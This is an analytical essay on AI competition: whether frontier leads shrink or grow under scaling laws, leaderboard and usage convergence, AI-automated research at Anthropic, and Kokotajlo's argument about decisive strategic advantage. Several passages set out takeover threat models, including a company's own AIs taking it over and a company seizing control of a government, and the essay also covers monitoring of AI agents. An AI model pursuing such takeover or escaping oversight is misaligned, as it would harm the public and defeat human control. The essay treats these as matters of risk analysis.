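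How fast the gap closes depends a good deal on the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys past studies and finds that nearly all get about 0.05 when they fit one power law to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. The exponent for the reducible part alone can be larger, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155. With that value, the leader's reducible loss is 30 per cent lower than the follower's, and the gap halves about every 14 months at the same pace of growth.

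Gundlach and his co-authors apply the argument to a harder case, in which the follower never spends more than $1,000 on training. The leader starts with the same budget and raises it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

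gap(t) = A × (3.9^t × C_0)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C_0)^(−α)

where C_0 is the compute that both had at the start. The gap grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because the leader has little reducible loss left. With an older exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

Measured in time, however, this follower falls further behind every year. At these growth rates, it is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 9.6 years behind after twenty, while the gap in loss shrinks to 44 per cent of its peak and then to 6 per cent. A shrinking gap in loss is therefore not evidence that leads are getting shorter.

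A small gap in loss is also hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, or 27 for a gap of 0.1 and 265 for a gap of 0.01. Human readers would need far more text. But there can be a large difference in skill even when the gap in loss is small. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, for example, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't.

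The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models at any price. When the researchers compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, though they call this result inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, because the argument assumes that all models are learning to imitate the same human text.

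### The same advantage on another measure

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the choice of measure. One of its examples is task length, meaning how long a human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Studies suggest that task length rises as a power of training compute.

The table shows the same two developers on both measures. The leader always has ten times the follower's compute. The exponent for task length is 0.3, an arbitrary figure chosen so that ten times the compute doubles the task length.

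| Growth in both developers' compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Follower's task length | Leader's task length | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times | 0.708 | 0.631 | 0.077 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 million times | 0.501 | 0.447 | 0.055 | 63 hours | 126 hours | 63 hours |

The gap in loss halves while the gap in task length grows 63-fold. If compute grows at a steady rate, the follower is the same number of months behind in every row.

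Small differences in error can produce large differences in task length because long tasks have many steps. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability q is

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

A model that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that succeeds at 99.5 per cent has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by half a percentage point.

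Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually vanishes even when the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. Subject to a technical condition on its shape, a measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, which hardly anything does. Loss, benchmark scores out of 100 and win rates are all meek, so the paper finds convergence on them.

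Task length has no upper limit. Nor does reliability counted in "nines" (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on), or a player's strength on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a player with twice an opponent's strength wins two games out of three. Win rates do have a limit, so they can stop rising while strength continues to grow. Chess programs keep getting stronger, for example, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so further improvement hardly changes their win rate against humans.

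Indices such as the ECI lie between these extremes. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader with a constant tenfold advantage in compute keeps the same lead in points. The lead widens only if that advantage grows. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the average gap in points between open-weight and closed models has stayed nearly constant.

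Even on a measure where followers eventually catch up, the gap usually widens before it shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. They assume that the frontier's task length doubles every seven months from GPT-4 onwards, and that a follower with a fixed budget moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. On these assumptions, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 and falls below 3 points by early 2033. By then the frontier model could complete tasks of about 14,000 hours and the follower tasks of 67 hours. They present these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

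The right measure depends on what the user needs. The paper compares two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the leader's advantage eventually stops mattering. The other wants to give the AI longer and longer jobs, and keeps benefiting from the better model. In a contest where the best entry takes the whole prize, even a tiny advantage could matter.

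Both papers assume that algorithmic progress reaches everyone. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson offer some support for this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They attribute progress at the frontier mainly to compute, with only modest contributions from any developer's own technology, and conclude that a company is unlikely to keep a lead unless its compute grows rapidly. If a leader did keep important methods secret, followers would gain more slowly, but they would still converge with the leader eventually on a meek measure, as long as some progress kept spreading.

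### Competing for votes

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) makes a similar prediction from a model of competition between developers. In the model, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and some developers turn investment into capability better than others. Each tries to maximize its wins in comparisons with rival models, minus the cost of its investment. In the version that covers change over time, developers look only one round ahead.

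The model predicts convergence under two conditions. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from an extra unit of investment eventually falls to zero. The second is a catch-up condition. Each developer has a gap to the leader in each capability, and summed over all developers and capabilities,

Σ (gap × improvement) ≥ β × Σ gap²

for some positive number β. Roughly, developers must improve most where they are furthest behind.

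Convergence requires diminishing returns as well as the catch-up condition. Suppose that β is 0.5, the leader gains 10 points each round, and a follower is 20 points behind. The follower satisfies the condition by also gaining 10 points each round, but it never closes the gap. In the model, winning has a limited value, so no developer spends more than a fixed amount per round. With diminishing returns, improvements then shrink towards zero. The catch-up condition ties the gaps to the size of the improvements, so the gaps shrink too.

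Developers in this model spend a fixed amount per round, and they converge because their progress gradually stops. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that actual spending on frontier training grows about threefold a year, so the theorem may have little bearing on the industry until that growth slows.

Raman and colleagues studied what has happened in practice using ratings from LM Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons. The study covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and eight categories of question.

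The researchers looked at the 106 times a new model replaced its developer's highest-rated one, across 12 developers. In each category, they compared the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, after adjusting for each developer's usual level in the category and for general changes in the category that quarter. Larger gaps went with larger improvements for 10 of the 12 developers.

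Luck in the votes could produce such a pattern, but its effect seems far too small to explain the result. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does the improvement when a new model replaces it. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the site's published error estimates, which lowered the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the models separately on each. Any improvement from one half to the other had to be luck, and it produced a slope of about 0.10. The split-vote check covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

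A different kind of regression to the mean is harder to rule out. A model may really be weak at mathematics, for instance because its developer made a poor choice in training, and the next model may return to the developer's usual standard. If each model's strength in a category varied randomly around that standard, independently of the last model's, the slope would be close to 1 even if no developer were catching up with another.

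In the researchers' breakdown of the gap by category, new models improved more where the developer's old model had been weak, but there was no sign that they improved more where the best rival was strong. If developers advanced mainly by copying whoever led each category, new models should have improved more where a rival was strong. The comparison would miss methods that improved every category at once, so it is only weak evidence against Robin Hanson's view that ideas leak between developers.

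### A crowded top of the table

The ratings give more direct evidence of convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent, and over the 50th by 66 per cent.

Part of the crowding near the top could come from developers releasing several similar models that each rank highly. Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers. The number within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, but the number within 200 points rose only 1.4-fold. Hanson expected a larger field to bring the runner-up closer to the winner, so new entrants may explain some of the crowding.

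Users' votes are also an imperfect measure of capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied the site, then called Chatbot Arena, from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

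Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 per cent. In one experiment, raising this data's share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent lifted a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The site had also quietly removed 205 of 243 models, which can make the remaining ratings less reliable. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site and had complained about how it was treated.

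Min, Pang and colleagues calculated in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that a few hundred rigged votes could also raise a model's rank.

These problems push the gaps in different directions. Private testing and extra data mostly favoured large companies, which would have widened the leader's margin over small developers. If followers later learned to produce answers that voters like, the margin would have narrowed without their models becoming correspondingly more capable. Voters may also find it harder to choose between two good answers to an everyday question than between two poor ones. That could explain why the top of LM Arena became so crowded while open-weight models stayed about as far behind on the ECI. The halving of the margin is good evidence that users see less difference between models, but weaker evidence that the models have become closer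 in ability on difficult work.

Developers still have different strengths, however. For each developer and category, Raman and colleagues measured whether the developer's best model did better or worse than its overall strength would suggest. In 29 of 104 cases, the result was the same in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category. If each developer had released five top models in this period, and each model had been equally likely to do better or worse, only six or seven cases would have been this consistent by chance. These differences grew at first and then shrank, but the developer that leads on average still may not be the best choice for a particular job.

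### Which models people use

Usage has spread out as well, at least on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) reported that open-weight models had reached about a third of the platform's traffic, measured in tokens. Two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight use in late 2024, but a year later no open-weight model had more than a quarter. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

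Raman and colleagues followed the platform until September 2026. They measured the spread of usage by the effective number of models, which is

N = 1 / Σ s_i²

where s_i is model i's share of all tokens. Four models with equal shares give an N of 4. If one of the four has 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, N is only about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number rose 2.4-fold for models and 2.7-fold for developers.

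Customers still mostly chose strong models. About 70 per cent of tokens went to models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader. A model 150 points behind should win about 30 per cent of its comparisons with the leader. Many customers evidently accept a somewhat weaker model, perhaps because it is cheaper or better at their task.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens and suggests that it over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Seven in ten OpenRouter customers use models from at least two providers. They can switch easily, whereas a company that has built its products around one provider may stay with it even when a rival's model is just as good.

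Counting tokens also gives cheap models a lot of weight. If two models have equal shares of the tokens but one costs ten times as much per token, the more expensive one accounts for 91 per cent of spending. The effective number of models is 2 by tokens and 1.2 by spending. A leader could therefore lose much of its share of usage while keeping most of the revenue that pays for its next training run.

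## Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive

A three-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is 19 per cent more capable than its rival, but if capability doubles every month, the same developer is eight times as capable. No lead since 2018 has let one developer overpower the others, but a lead of the same length could become more dangerous if AI progress sped up sharply.

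### Kokotajlo's argument

In August 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. In the industrial era, Kokotajlo thought, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could plausibly have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times that pace and about four months at 100 times.

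No country got 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo thought this was because ideas could be stolen or leaked over decades and from anywhere in a country's economy. A company would have to guard its ideas for only a few months or years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until four years after the United States. Kokotajlo also thought that being the known leader would attract talent and investment, and that large companies could lobby for rules that kept rivals out.

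Christiano objected that a company needs equipment and technology from the rest of the economy. A project that kept its inventions to itself would have little to trade for them, so projects that traded would progress much faster. But a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their closed models, although rivals can learn something from every answer they buy by training their own models on it, which is called distillation.

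Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight a government it could gain control of, for instance through lobbying backed by advanced technology. He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had taken over the company first.

### Shared ideas and calendar time

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

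He compared two projects that share none of their ideas to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind provided 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration and pushed the second car just as hard. The distance still grows slightly, but the delay shrinks a great deal.

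Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and gains 100 more each year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own secrets. The follower gains only the public ones. Its forward-looking lag in years is

lag = G / (p × n)

where G is the gap in ideas, n is the number of ideas the leader gains each year and p is the public share. With these figures the lag is 100/90 years, or about 13 months.

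If the pace rises tenfold, the follower gains 900 ideas a year and the lag drops at once to 1.3 months. After a year the leader has found another 100 secret ideas, which doubles its lead to 200. But the follower needs only 2.7 months to find that many, so the lag is still four-fifths shorter than it was before the pace rose.

The result depends on the public share. Every row in the table starts from a gap of 100 ideas and a lag of 13 months. The pace then rises tenfold and the public share changes to the figure shown.

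| Public share | Lag at once | Lag after one year | Time until the gap reaches 3,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 months | 2.7 months | 29 years |
| 70% | 1.7 months | 6.9 months | 9.7 years |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 4.0 months | 32 months | 4.1 years |

After a year, the follower is further behind than at the start only if the public share has fallen below about 52 per cent. At a 90 per cent share, the lag would take nine years to grow back to 13 months.

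The last column uses Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead, which is 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 3,000 ideas. By that standard, nobody gains a decisive advantage for decades if progress runs ten times as fast and 90 per cent of it is public. At 100 times the old pace, every figure in the column would be a tenth as large, and a developer would gain a decisive advantage in less than three years even if 90 per cent of progress were public.

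It therefore matters whether the danger comes from the number of secret ideas or the number of months, and Kokotajlo was unsure. When a reader suggested that the ability to overpower others should depend on ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said that a better model might be built that way. He also guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the example, a company keeping that 30 per cent secret would need almost ten years at the tenfold pace and about one year at the hundredfold pace.

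Faster progress could reduce the public share. Another reader pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as technology. If the follower still received only 90 ideas a year while the leader gained 1,000, the share would fall to 9 per cent, and after a year the follower would need 11 years to catch up. This is an extreme case, since the follower's own research would presumably speed up too. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader, but did not know whether they would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

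For real companies, the public share has to include every idea a follower gets by any route, including hiring, distillation and independent discovery. At a steady pace of progress, a share of 90 per cent would have added about four months to the followers' lag over three years. But the waits among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have become shorter since GPT-4 led for a year. The effective share among these three has therefore probably been close to 100 per cent, even though they publish much less than they used to. However, faster progress since 2024 would also have shortened the waits.

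Shorter leads leave less time for safety testing. A developer with a 13-month lead can use some of that time to test a model before release. If every developer worked ten times faster, that lead would shrink to about six weeks, but tests that rely on human judgement might take as long as before.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could lower the share of discoveries that become public, because fewer would pass through people who can change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. It could also speed up one developer without speeding up the rest. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's own use of AI in research.

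According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work without people. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system checked every action they took. Anthropic built that system for safety, but a company could use a similar one to stop its AI workers from leaking secrets.

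The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was, so the estimate relies on Anthropic's models assessing their own work.

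A share of the work is also not a share of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that stay slow limit the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would run only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would also have to speed up the work it shares with people. If it helped with 90 per cent of the work, that 90 per cent would have to go 2.25 times as fast.

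By November there was evidence that the pace had doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR studied internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

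METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by expanding training compute faster. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the share at about 80 per cent. If so, Kokotajlo's original worry no longer depends on a hypothetical future, because at least one leading developer's models are already speeding up its research.

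The size of the effect is less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. According to thezvi, the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a lasting acceleration relies partly on scores for models that only Anthropic can test.

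Staff estimates are higher still, but harder to believe. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If 90 per cent of the work went 12 times as fast, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of almost six, about three times what METR found. The employees may have overestimated, or they may now finish less important tasks.

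Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

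On 10 November Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

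### A lead when only one developer speeds up

Suppose two developers each gain 14 ECI points a year, about the recent pace, and one is three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 3.5 points but the lead falls to six weeks. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap reaches 17.5 points after a year, and the follower would need another 15 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. The backward-looking lag, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, would be only seven and a half months.

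Anthropic's rivals are also trying to speed up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR investigated only Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2's few weeks at the top of the Progress Index are too short to show that Anthropic's lead was growing.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue by itself, because better AI speeds up research but the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Suppose each step in capability makes research *a* times as fast and the next step *b* times as hard. Each step then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the previous one. If *a* is larger than *b*, each step comes sooner than the last, but if *b* is larger, progress slows down again unless people add more resources.

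A short lead could become very large if each step of progress took less time than the one before. Suppose the first step takes six months, each later step takes half as long as the previous one, and the follower is on the same path three months behind. When the leader completes its first step, the follower has completed none. Just over five months later, the leader has completed four steps and the follower one. The lead is still three months, but it has grown from one step to three. The gap would be smaller if the leader's ideas reached the follower along the way.

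METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more data. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. But a single year in which the pace roughly doubled gives little information about whether a will stay larger than b.

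### Models and methods the public cannot see

Before METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to leave out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining the speed-up in the company's AI development would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

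If McCandlish is right, Anthropic has methods that at least some rivals lack. These would be real examples of the secret ideas in the worked example, but outsiders can't count them or find out whether OpenAI and Google have discovered the same ones. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep quiet even about methods its closest rivals already know.

A developer can also keep a finished model to itself. Anthropic's employees, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April and gave access to selected partners. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates by eye from a chart that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. If the chart uses the same scale as Epoch's ECI, Mythos Preview was only about a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

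On that rough estimate, a rival had almost caught up 16 days after the announcement and 58 days after Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview. Rivals took longer to match its hacking ability. GPT-5.5 trailed it by 16 percentage points on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks, was available by late August, about six months after Anthropic's staff got access.

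A few weeks of exclusive access can still have large effects. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public had access to the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Other AI tools may have found some of them. A hostile developer could have kept such flaws secret and used them for attacks. However, this would be far from overpowering every rival, and defenders can repair flaws once they discover them.

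Anthropic has since trained stronger models that it kept for internal use, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had therefore existed for at least three months without a public release. Rivals have typically needed about that long to match a new record on the ECI. Anthropic's real lead could be three months longer than public releases suggest, or no longer at all if OpenAI had an equally good unreleased model.

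Holding a model back for three months also hides more progress when progress is faster. The delay hides 3.5 points if models improve by 14 ECI points a year, and seven if they improve twice as fast. Seven points was the largest gap in late summer 2026 between the two leading companies and Google, Meta or xAI. During those months, the developer can use the unreleased model to build the next one, while engineers elsewhere have to work with models already on sale.

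Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could tell how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. To measure its lead over OpenAI or Google, they would also need scores for those companies' unreleased models on the same tests.
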